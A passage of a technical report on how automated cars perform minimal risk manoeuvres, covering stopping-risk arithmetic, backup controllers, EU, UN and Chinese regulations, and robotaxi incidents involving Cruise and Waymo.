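Or it can drive 2 km to the next exit, with a crash risk of 1 in 5,000 per kilometre:

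2 × 1/5,000 = 0.04%

Driving to the exit is five times safer. The choice reverses when the two risks are equal, which happens at a driving risk of

0.2% ÷ 2 km = 0.1% per km, or 1 in 1,000

If the fault makes each kilometre more dangerous than that, the car should stop. The choice depends just as much on the waiting time, and if help could arrive in under 4 minutes, waiting in lane would be better even at the original driving risk.

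A shoulder changes the comparison. Suppose that one begins 500 m ahead and that waiting on it carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 per minute. Ignoring any risk after the car has left the motorway, the three options compare as follows:

| Option | Risk while driving | Risk while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | – | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Drive 500 m to the shoulder | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
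| Drive 2 km to the exit | 0.04% | – | 0.04% |

The shoulder is slightly safer than the exit. Once the car is on the shoulder, it should stay there, because waiting adds only 0.02%. Kröger and Brettin also conclude, without giving figures, that a remote operator may be right to leave a car on the shoulder even if it seems able to continue, because rejoining fast traffic is itself dangerous.

Real decisions are harder, mainly because nobody knows the risk per kilometre for a car with a fault that has just appeared. If the best estimate is a range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 500, the calculation can't determine whether to stop in lane or go on to the exit. Crashes also differ in severity. If a crash on the way to the exit would do three times as much harm as one while waiting, the choice reverses at a risk of 1 in 3,000 per kilometre. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework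 for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, handle severity by setting separate limits for several levels of injury. They simulate a car that has to consider both a jaywalking pedestrian ahead and a vehicle close behind, the same conflict that makes hard braking risky.

The maker also has to consider how often the car will stop. According to Kröger and Brettin, the criteria for an MRC in the 2021 paper on hierarchies are the frequency of MRMs, the risk of the position and how readily someone can resolve the situation. Ten in-lane stops per million kilometres, each lasting 20 minutes at the risk above, would cause 0.02 crashes per million kilometres across the fleet, or one every 50 million kilometres. Sending help twice as fast or halving the number of stops would halve the crash rate.

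Kröger and Brettin suggest removing a stretch of road from the ODD if it offers no acceptable stop, even though the car can drive there. One example is a long tunnel without a shoulder. This would shrink many ODDs considerably, so a maker might reasonably choose instead to let the car enter such a stretch only when all its backup systems are working.

### The manoeuvre, step by step

Suppose that the motorway car is in the lane next to the shoulder at 130 km/h when its main power supply fails. The backup battery can run the computers, brakes and steering for 25 seconds. A stop on the shoulder might go like this:

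1. The car checks its remaining power, braking, steering and sensors, and rules out every option that needs more than it has. It cannot reach the exit on 25 seconds of power.
2. It switches on the hazard lights and tells the people inside that it is going to stop.
3. It slows to 80 km/h at 2 m/s², which takes 6.9 seconds and 203 m.
4. It checks that the shoulder is clear and moves across by 3.5 m in 6 seconds, covering 133 m.
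5. It brakes to a standstill at 3 m/s², which takes 7.4 seconds and 82 m.
6. It applies the parking brake and calls for help.

The manoeuvre takes 20.3 seconds and 418 m, compared with 9 seconds and 163 m for a stop in lane. The car therefore has under 5 seconds to spare. If a broken-down lorry is blocking the shoulder, the car can look for a clear stretch for about another 100 m, but must then stop in lane while it still has the power to do so. ISO provides for such a change of MRM type during the manoeuvre. In a similar example from the consortium, stop-and-go traffic keeps a car from reaching the roadside until its reserve power runs low.

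Braking has to leave some grip for steering, because both use the same tyre grip. On a damp road that allows 4 m/s² in total, a car braking at 4 m/s² has nothing left for steering. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it has √(4² − 3²) = 2.6 m/s² left. A smooth sideways shift of 3.5 m needs at most 0.6 m/s² of sideways acceleration if it takes 6 seconds, but up to 2.4 m/s² if it takes 3 seconds. The car should move across gently, so it should do most of its braking before and after the shift.

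The plan must also be based on the braking the car still has available. If a fault limits braking to 3 m/s², an in-lane stop from 130 km/h takes 217 m, which is 54 m more than a plan based on 4 m/s² would allow. The final hold must not depend on power. The consortium wants the car to stay in place after it loses electricity, and a parking brake that locks mechanically does this.

According to ISO, the ADS cannot return to normal driving automatically once an MRM has started. This rule prevents a car from moving back and forth between the lane and the shoulder as its sensor readings change. It also means a false alarm leads to a complete stop unless a person takes over.

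### A path planned in advance

The car needs to prepare a stopping plan while its main computer still works, because the computer may be unable to produce one after a failure. For example, the planner can calculate two paths ten times a second: the intended path and a second one that branches off it and ends in a stop. The car continues along the first path only as long as the second is free of obstacles. If the planner fails to produce a new pair, a separate controller follows the last stopping path it received.

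This arrangement also restricts normal driving, as it should. A car overtaking a lorry cannot plan to stop on the shoulder because the lorry is in the way, so its stopping path ends in the overtaking lane, which is probably the worst place on the motorway to stop. A careful planner would postpone overtaking if a sensor had already begun to malfunction.

A stored path is soon out of date, though. Another vehicle can pull into it during the 9 seconds of an in-lane stop from 130 km/h. The controller may also be unable to follow the path accurately. If it has no view of the lane and steers only by wheel speeds and a motion sensor, a constant heading error of 0.3° would carry the car 0.85 m sideways over the 163 m it takes to stop. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m on either side, so it would end up across the line. From 60 km/h, it would drift 0.18 m. At motorway speed,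 the backup therefore needs its own view of the lane and of whatever is ahead.

### An independent backup controller

Under the functional-safety standard ISO 26262, a system must reach a safe state after a fault that could cause a hazard. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) concludes that an ADS needs redundancy across most of its elements, so that no single fault can keep it from reaching an MRC. One way to provide this redundancy is a small controller that only stops the car. Ackermann's 2023 dissertation on a "safe halt" assigns the MRM to a system separate from the ADS.

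The backup should be much simpler than the main system. It doesn't need to overtake or read signs, so engineers can test it more thoroughly, but it also has fewer options for stopping. A controller that senses only the road ahead can stop in its lane but cannot safely cross to the shoulder. It makes sense for the main system to use the shoulder whenever it still works well enough, and for the backup to stop in lane otherwise.

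The backup helps only if the fault that stops the main system leaves it working. The two should therefore not share any of the following:

| Shared part | How one fault could disable both |
|---|---|
| Power supply | A short circuit switches off both computers |
| Computer or software | The same bug crashes both at the same moment |
| Sensors | A stone breaks the only forward camera |
| Data network | A faulty device floods the network, and no commands get through |
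| Brake and steering electronics | Both controllers send correct commands to a dead actuator |
| Position estimate | Both follow the same wrong map position off the road |

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two controllers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a trip. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 trip in 100 million. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables both, both fail in about 1 trip in a million, a hundred times as often. A third identical controller would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. Kröger and Brettin draw the same lesson from nuclear power, where engineers found that adding emergency generators could not achieve extremely low failure rates and turned to generators of different designs.

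The main and backup systems will always share some things, such as the tyres, the road and the weather. Fog that obscures the main camera's view will also obscure a backup camera's, so a backup sensor of another type, such as radar, is better than a second camera. Engineers also need a rule for which system controls the brakes, because two controllers commanding them at once could be worse than one. The switch between the systems should be very simple and select the backup if the main system's regular signal stops.

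Standards disagree on whether a stop by such a backup counts as an MRM. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* compares the definitions. Under SAE's definition, a user or the ADS reaches the MRC, while ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any fault, does not specify who or what does. ISO 23793-1 treats the MRM as a function of the ADS. If the ADS is completely incapacitated and the vehicle stops by other means, the stop is a "failure mitigation strategy". The label affects whether a maker can say that its system always reaches an MRC.

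### The EU requirements

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area, between fixed hubs, or in valet parking. It would apply to the motorway car if it ran without a driver between two depots. Such a car must perform an MRM when it reaches the limits of its ODD or when a failure prevents it from driving.

During the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), the car must aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², though it may brake harder after a severe failure. If the failure affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must take account of the braking or steering that still works. The car must stop completely "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. The requirement doesn't rank the possible places or specify how far the car should go to find one, so the maker has to justify its own ranking.

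The car must signal the planned stop to the people inside and to other road users, for instance with its hazard lights. Passengers must also be able to request an MRM, which differs from an emergency brake because the ADS still looks for a safe place to stop.

The car may leave the MRC only once its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. A car that stopped for heavy rain can move off when the rain has eased, but one with a failed sensor has to stay. The exception is that an on-board or remote operator may ask the ADS to move the car to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed, the 500 m to the shoulder in the earlier example would take 5 minutes, and the 2 km to the exit would take 20, as long as the wait for help. The car therefore has to choose between lane, shoulder and exit before it stops.

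According to Kröger and Brettin, ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to be involved when a vehicle moves off again after a safe stop, whereas the EU rule accepts the car's own checks. The EU's approach seems reasonable after a passing shower. After a fault, however, the ADS would be checking itself with equipment that may be faulty, so involving a person is worth the delay.

In March 2026 the EU added rules for valet parking. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a car that only appears to leave its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, may continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside. That is sensible in a car park, where the top speed is 30 km/h, but a car at 130 km/h would travel 72 m if it waited two seconds for confirmation.

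China has been more explicit about where to stop. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* reports that the standard, GB 44721-2026, will take effect on 1 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a level 3 system must be able to change lanes during the MRM and must aim for the roadside. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver then has to restart the vehicle before using the system again.

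### The 2026 UN guidance

The new UN rules specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. A UN working group has drafted guidance on both. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a version in which the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking spot, depending on the situation and on what the system can do.

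This list contains most of the hierarchy but doesn't put it in order. A maker whose car always stops in lane could cite the guidance to claim that this is an accepted end state. The phrase "system capabilities" makes this easier, because it makes the car's own limits the standard. The Stanford commentary's "expected" MRC would solve this problem.

An earlier draft suggested that features with no fallback user could meet a lower standard for the final state. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that SAE objected in April 2026 and proposed that, after an ODD exit, features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. SAE's position is stronger, because if either kind deserved leniency, it would be the one with a fallback user, who can at least drive the car away after the stop.

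Four days later, another proposal recommended leaving out an explanation of how the two kinds of feature might differ in fallback. The experts had not fully explored the differences and preferred not to speculate (GlobalAutoRegs), so the question is still open. The working party on automated vehicles has since sent the guidance to the UN vehicle forum for possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

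SAE also pointed out a gap in reporting. Manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a car that reached it in a dangerous spot, because the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A record of failures alone would therefore omit a car that stopped as designed just beyond a blind bend.

### Aircraft, trains and ships

In a go-around, pilots abandon an approach and climb away, for instance because the runway detector has failed. Published instrument approaches have long included a missed-approach route, so the path is usually ready beforehand. The motorway car's planner also prepares a path in advance, and does so ten times a second.

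A go-around needs height as well as thrust. At 70 m/s on a 3° path, the aeroplane descends at 3.7 m/s. If the crew takes 2 seconds to respond and then slows the descent by 1 m/s every second, the aeroplane loses about 14 m before it starts to climb. The detector's domain reaches down to 0.08 nautical miles, where the aeroplane is 6 to 10 m high. If the detector fails there, the wheels may touch the runway before the climb begins. Crews train for this, but the detector's designers cannot assume that withdrawing its output is equally safe along the whole approach. A go-around also uses fuel, and the aeroplane must still land afterwards.

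The signalling that protects a stopped train has to keep the next train's braking distance clear. At 100 km/h and a deceleration of 1 m/s², that distance is 386 m. Even with this protection, some places are bad for stopping, such as tunnels and high bridges, where passengers cannot easily get out. On some railways, the driver can override a passenger's emergency brake to reach a better place, much as the EU rules let an ADS choose where to stop when a passenger asks it to.

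Cutting a ship's engine can put it in more danger. A rudder works by deflecting moving water, so a ship that slows to a stop loses most of its steering while wind and current continue to push it. The less disruptive options are to slow down while keeping enough speed to steer, or to head for open water. A ship can also hold its position if it has power, or anchor if the water is shallow enough. Some ships that work beside oil platforms must hold position even after a fire or flood in one compartment, so their builders put the backup engines and controls behind fireproof and watertight walls.

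## What happened when deployed vehicles stopped

Cruise programmed its robotaxis to pull over out of traffic after a minor collision. In October 2023, one of them did this with a pedestrian trapped underneath, when it should have stayed where it was. In December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped in traffic during a power cut and stayed there too long, waiting for remote staff to respond.

### The Cruise crash

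Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the reconstruction with California's utilities regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges Exponent's timeline with one from Cruise's lawyers.

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan and an empty Cruise car set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She had already passed through the Cruise car's lane when the Nissan hit her and threw her back into that lane, where the Cruise car hit her. The times below start from that second impact.

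| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect while the car is still moving |
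| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m |

Exponent found no broken sensor or software fault, and its account does not suggest that the car had left its ODD. The car misjudged the collision. Its collision detector used the objects the car had been tracking to locate the impact, but the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car. The car therefore began to pull over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify its position as a proper place to stop.

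The fault therefore lay partly in the monitoring, but mainly in the choice of stop. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should know where every pedestrian is, including under itself, before it moves, and that a brief wait for remote staff is justified. This seems right, because a rule that is safe only when the collision detector is correct will fail in the confused situations that follow a crash. Cruise's car stood still for a twentieth of a second, which gave nobody time to intervene. The remote staff knew that the car had hit someone, but Koopman found no sign that they called the emergency services. A bystander made the call.

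One stop in this sequence did help, because without it the car might have dragged the woman up to 30 m. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made one wheel turn differently from the others, and a monitor unrelated to pedestrian detection responded by stopping the car.

It is unclear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman, citing the body of the same analysis, writes that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented any contact. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, stopping within 6.6 m from that speed requires a deceleration of about 7 m/s², which is possible on a dry road. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, it requires over 10 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. The record also does not distinguish the injuries caused by the dragging from those caused by the two impacts. Exponent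 relied on Cruise's data, and Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of the collision software and describes an update that would have kept the car where it was. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. A single crash is weak evidence, but it fits the higher rate better.

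### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood waiting in traffic.

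According to Waymo, requests began to rise far above normal at about 5 pm. It suspended the service at 5:55 pm, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, so suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly.

The cars were designed for dark signals and apparently recognised them, so the main failure was in remote support. The outage made many cars call for help at once, as with the thirty cars that meet the same fog bank. Cars that waited in a traffic lane made the problem worse by blocking it until somebody answered. The operational design domain may also have been at fault, because a limit written for one car at one junction doesn't restrict how many cars may need help at the same time. It is not public whether Waymo had set any limit for the fleet. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser quoted in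 Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), considered the event foreseeable because California often loses power.

Experts in the same article suspected that the blackout had also interrupted the mobile network, which Waymo's account doesn't mention. An interruption would matter for the remedy, because extra staff can't help a car that has no connection.

The stopped cars also blocked one another. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

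Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, summarised by the county transport authority (SFCTA), the company also described more training for its emergency hotline staff and a way to prioritise urgent problems. It declined to disclose how many cars each remote worker looks after or how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic. Cars that request fewer checks should block fewer junctions, but Waymo introduced the checks out of caution and has not published evidence that its cars cross dark junctions as safely without them.

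### Fire crews and an ambulance

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state, lists three emergency responses that Waymo cars obstructed that day.

| Dispatched | Destination | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:18 pm | The substation fire | The first crew found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other units in |
| 5:14 pm | A call near Natoma and 7th Streets | A disabled car stopped the ambulance; staff rang Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and it arrived 40 minutes late |
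| 5:32 pm | A fire near Grant Avenue | A car blocked a second unit; a dispatcher rang Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53 |

The obstruction at the substation came more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably doesn't explain it. In the other two cases, both the alert and the remote support failed, because the crews had found the problem but couldn't reach anyone who could solve it. Near Grant Avenue, the city had also sent robotaxi companies two messages telling them to avoid the area before it called. The filing doesn't establish whether the car received that instruction or was unable to move, and it doesn't report what happened to the ambulance's patient.

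Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline that afternoon and evening, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. SFMTA believes they spent most of that time on hold. The hotline's weakness was already known, because on 8 June 2025 dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to it without getting an effective response.

If a robotaxi is in the way, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may let the firefighters take control. These steps take people away from the fire. A car that blocks an ambulance can still count as in a minimal risk condition, even though it puts a patient in danger.

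Traffic alone can also strand vehicles. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes the night of 4 July 2026, when cars got stuck near the Golden Gate Bridge and some ran out of power and had to be towed. No injuries were reported. The loss of power suggests a planning failure, because a car stuck in a jam needs enough charge to drive out of it. The article doesn't establish whether the cars warned of low charge or whether Waymo could have pulled them out earlier.

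### Flooded streets

Heavy rain flooded parts of the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. But one car blocked traffic at the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo paused the service at about 11 am, and it was still paused at 3 pm.

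Reducing the fleet was a sensible use of the forecast, but some cars were still on the road when the streets flooded. A regional forecast can't show which junction will flood, and a car's cameras and lidar measure the surface of the water rather than its depth. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), quoting a local news site, reports water up to three feet deep in places, far too deep for an ordinary car.

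It is not clear which part of the system failed, because the published accounts don't include data from the car at Oak and Cole or the rain and water limits in Waymo's ODD. The car may have detected the water and stopped on purpose, in which case the monitor worked but the car stopped in a poor place. It may instead have driven in without recognising the flood. The clearest fault is that the company decided to pause only after at least one car was already in trouble.

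### Cars that should have stopped earlier

Waymo's cars have also kept driving where they should not have. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles in June 2026 after some passed ramp-closure signs and entered motorway construction zones. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) says the incidents happened in San Francisco and Phoenix and that the software could not recognise the closures.

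The problem recurred, and on 17 November the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) attributes the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the DMV cited three cars that had driven into closed work zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another that had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic.

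Waymo then filed two more recalls, for closed freeway lanes and for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, the whole fleet. Another report gives 3,871, which may be an outdated figure from June. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy.

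The monitor was at fault here, because a car can't warn anyone about a closure or select a stop in response if it hasn't detected the closure. It is unclear whether the June update failed to fix the original error or the November cases had a different cause.

### What the authorities did

California's regulators acted mainly after incidents, by suspending Cruise's permit and restricting where Waymo could drive. San Francisco asked the state to have companies prepare in advance. SFMTA wants them to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, consult local agencies, disclose where cars stop and for how long, and test the plans in joint exercises. In July 2026, after the fireworks, the city's mayor called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

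Texas has also tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders there or elsewhere. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new regulations will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. A state can withdraw a licence, as California did with Cruise. Emergency response plans are less useful if nobody tests them. Before the power cut, Waymo had a hotline and had trained more than 25,000 first responders, but dispatchers still waited on hold. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to demand proof that a fleet can cope with an earthquake. A simple test of remote support could have several hundred cars request help at once and measure how long the last one waits.

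### How often cars stop and need retrieval

The best public figures on stops come from the power cut. Waymo disclosed that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes.

| Event | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stoppages of more than two minutes | 1,593 | 1.9 per vehicle |
| Manual retrievals | At least 63 | 4% of stoppages |
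| Robotaxi incidents reported to the city | 42 | 2.6% of stoppages |
| Recorded obstructions of fire or ambulance crews | 3 | 0.2% of stoppages |

SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that must be the number of stoppages, because there were only 829 vehicles. If every vehicle had been in service for all 11 hours, there would have been about one stoppage every 5.7 vehicle-hours. The true rate was higher because Waymo suspended the service partway through. The city's count of 42 incidents covers slightly different hours, from 2 pm to midnight, and the city believes it missed many. It counted six incidents on the previous Saturday.

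These figures cover one very bad day, and Waymo has not published the number of stoppages on an ordinary day, so outsiders cannot work out how many the power cut added. The company treats the detailed data, including durations and locations, as confidential. Many of the stoppages may not have been minimal risk manoeuvres, since a car waiting for permission to cross a junction is still performing its driving task. A count of completed minimal risk manoeuvres could therefore leave out most of the blocked lanes.

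In its defence, Waymo claims that its robotaxis are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries (reported in Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). By December 2025 they had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. If human drivers caused one such crash every 5 million miles and Waymo's cars half as many (both figures are invented), there would have been ten fewer crashes over that distance. That could easily outweigh the harm from the blockages described here, and a few days of blockages don't disprove Waymo's claim. But crash rates don't include harm to patients whose ambulances arrive late. They also don't show how much of the benefit comes from stopping, because the cars may crash less simply by driving more carefully.

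Individual cases can't show how often stopping helps either. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 stops a year, of which 50 prevent a crash and 10 block a fire engine. Reporters and investigators will hear about the 10 blocked fire engines but not the 50 prevented crashes, because a prevented crash leaves no damage to report or investigate. They would hear about the same 10 if the stops had prevented only one crash. To tell these situations apart, a company would have to record every stop and estimate what would have happened without it, for instance by replaying the recordings in simulation. Cruise searched its driving data and ran simulations after the 2023 crash, but only to estimate how often the harmful pull-over might happen again.

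## Showing an assessor that the boundary is respected

In the European Union (EU), an approval authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the first outsider to examine the evidence may be an investigator after a crash. Either way, the assessor has to find out which operational design domain (ODD) the manufacturer declared, why the manufacturer believes the vehicle recognises each limit, how the vehicle performed in tests, and what has happened on the road since.

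### The declared domain

The application form in EU Regulation 2022/1426 has one entry for the ODD and its boundary conditions and another for the design measures that keep the car safe when conditions are outside the ODD. The manufacturer must also submit an operating manual that lists restrictions such as "no snow". The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) has since published guidance on the ODD and on the tests that authorities carry out.

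The new UN rules require a similar description. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the January draft, the description covers geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic. The motorway car's file has no entry for lighting or other road users, so its maker would have to add both.

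The UN rules do not supply a common vocabulary for describing the ODD. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group that drafted them listed an ODD taxonomy among the topics the original texts did not address. A maker could therefore still write "heavy rain", and the assessor would have to insist on a rate in mm/h.

### Duties at the boundary in EU law

Section 3 of Annex II to the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 sets out what an automated driving system (ADS) must do at the limits of its ODD.

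| Duty of the ADS | Example for the motorway car |
|---|---|
| Recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD | Measure rain and visibility, and identify the road |
| Determine whether it may be activated | Refuse to start when visibility is 150 m |
| Detect and respond when a condition is not met | Respond when visibility drops below 200 m |
| Anticipate exits | Plan for the end of the mapped motorway |
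| Perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) at the boundary and warn any operator | Stop in a safe place and alert the control room |

The regulation also lists conditions that the ADS must recognise: rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog and mist, road and lane markings, road category and, where relevant, geographical area. This adds the check for snow that the motorway car's specification lacked. The list omits the state of the road surface, so the car could still comply while driving too fast on a road still wet from a downpour.

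Under the rain rule, a car doing 100 km/h is outside its ODD when rain reaches 4.1 mm/h. Read literally, the last duty in the table would require the car to stop, although slowing to 80 km/h would be enough. But the regulation's definition of a "control strategy" mentions temporary speed reductions as a response to reaching the boundary, so an authority might accept slowing down.

Regulation 2026/481 left all of these duties unchanged. For valet parking only, the European Commission added that a car must go directly to a minimal risk condition (MRC) when it detects misuse or damage. The operating manual must also contain a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD.

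### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185 have nearly the same technical content but different legal effects. Twelve parties, including the EU, China and the United States, voted for the global regulation on 24 June 2026, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained (GlobalAutoRegs). The global regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each party is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and to notify the UN forum if it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own rules. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, is instead updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs).

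Under the United Nations notice, the objection period for Regulation 185 runs until about 30 January 2027, although UN News reported in June that the new rules would take effect in about a month. The forum may not adopt the accompanying guidance until March, so authorities could receive their first applications before agreeing how to interpret the rules. The latest draft of the guidance, dated 13 November, covers the structure of the safety case and monitoring after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs).

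GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that both regulations rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and reports from service than on fixed tests with pass marks. The draft requires that the ADS's driving "shall not cause a collision". Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft. This approach makes sense because no fixed list of tests could cover every ODD, but two authorities could reach different decisions on the same evidence.

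The maker must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, stresses that no single method is enough. Authorities can question whether a test environment was suitable and demand demonstrations or further tests.

### A safety case for one boundary

A safety case is a set of claims about a system, with evidence for each claim and an argument that connects them. Under the UN rules, its overall claim is that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. A complete case for a car may run to thousands of pages, but the part about a single boundary can be short.

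Take the motorway car's visibility limit. The maker claims that the car reports an exit before visibility drops below 200 m, and that this is early enough. The claim depends on five others:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| With 200 m of visibility, the car can stop for an obstacle at 130 km/h | Stopping-distance formula and brake tests |
| The sensor is wrong by at most 20 m and takes at most 2 seconds | Comparison with a reference instrument in fog, spray and darkness |
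| Visibility falls by at most 5 m per second | Records from roadside sensors |
| The monitor reports an exit at any reading of 230 m or less | Code review and tests |
| After the report, the car hands over or stops safely | Track tests with and without a driver who responds |

The argument connecting the second, third and fourth claims is the earlier calculation: 230 − 20 − (5 × 2) = 200 m.

An assessor should look for conditions in which a claim is false. The claim about stopping fails on a very wet road, where the car needs 253 m to stop. The claim about falling visibility fails at a sharp-edged fog bank. A car approaching one at 130 km/h gets 36 m closer every second, so its view shrinks by 72 m, rather than 10 m, during the sensor's 2-second delay. The report could then come when the car can see only 138 m.

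The safety case exposed two assumptions that a demonstration on a clear day would not have tested. The maker could add a sensor for the road surface and get fog warnings from the road operator. It could also argue that sharp-edged fog is rare enough to accept, but it would need data on how often such fog occurs.

The monitor's threshold also depends on the exact wording of the main claim. If the maker claims that the car will have handed over control or stopped before visibility falls to 200 m, the monitor needs the 325 m threshold calculated earlier.

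The fifth claim is hard to support when there is little time for a handover. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a car in this situation should go straight to its fallback (GlobalAutoRegs). At the fog bank, this would require the immediate stop that Regulation 157 reserves for severe failures.

A weakness of any safety case is that the manufacturer writes it and chooses the evidence. The UN rules provide for independent audits of the manufacturer's safety management, but an audit of procedures may not reveal that nobody tested the visibility sensor in spray. The assessor therefore needs access to failed tests as well as successful ones.

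### Tests inside, at and across the boundary

Tests well inside the domain show whether the car drives properly and whether its monitor stays quiet. Tests near the boundary have to allow for sensor error. With an error of up to 20 m and a threshold of 230 m, the monitor may correctly give either answer when the true visibility is between 210 and 250 m. A test plan for this boundary might look like this:

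| True visibility | Required result |
|---|---|
| Steady at 400 m | Automated driving available, no alarm |
| Steady at 260 m, system already on | No alarm |
| Steady at 230 m | Either result is acceptable |
| Steady at 205 m | Exit reported |
| Falling by 5 m per second | Exit reported before 200 m |
| Falling by 10 m per second | Record how late the report comes; 190 m is the worst case expected |
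| Steady at 150 m, system off | The system refuses to switch on |

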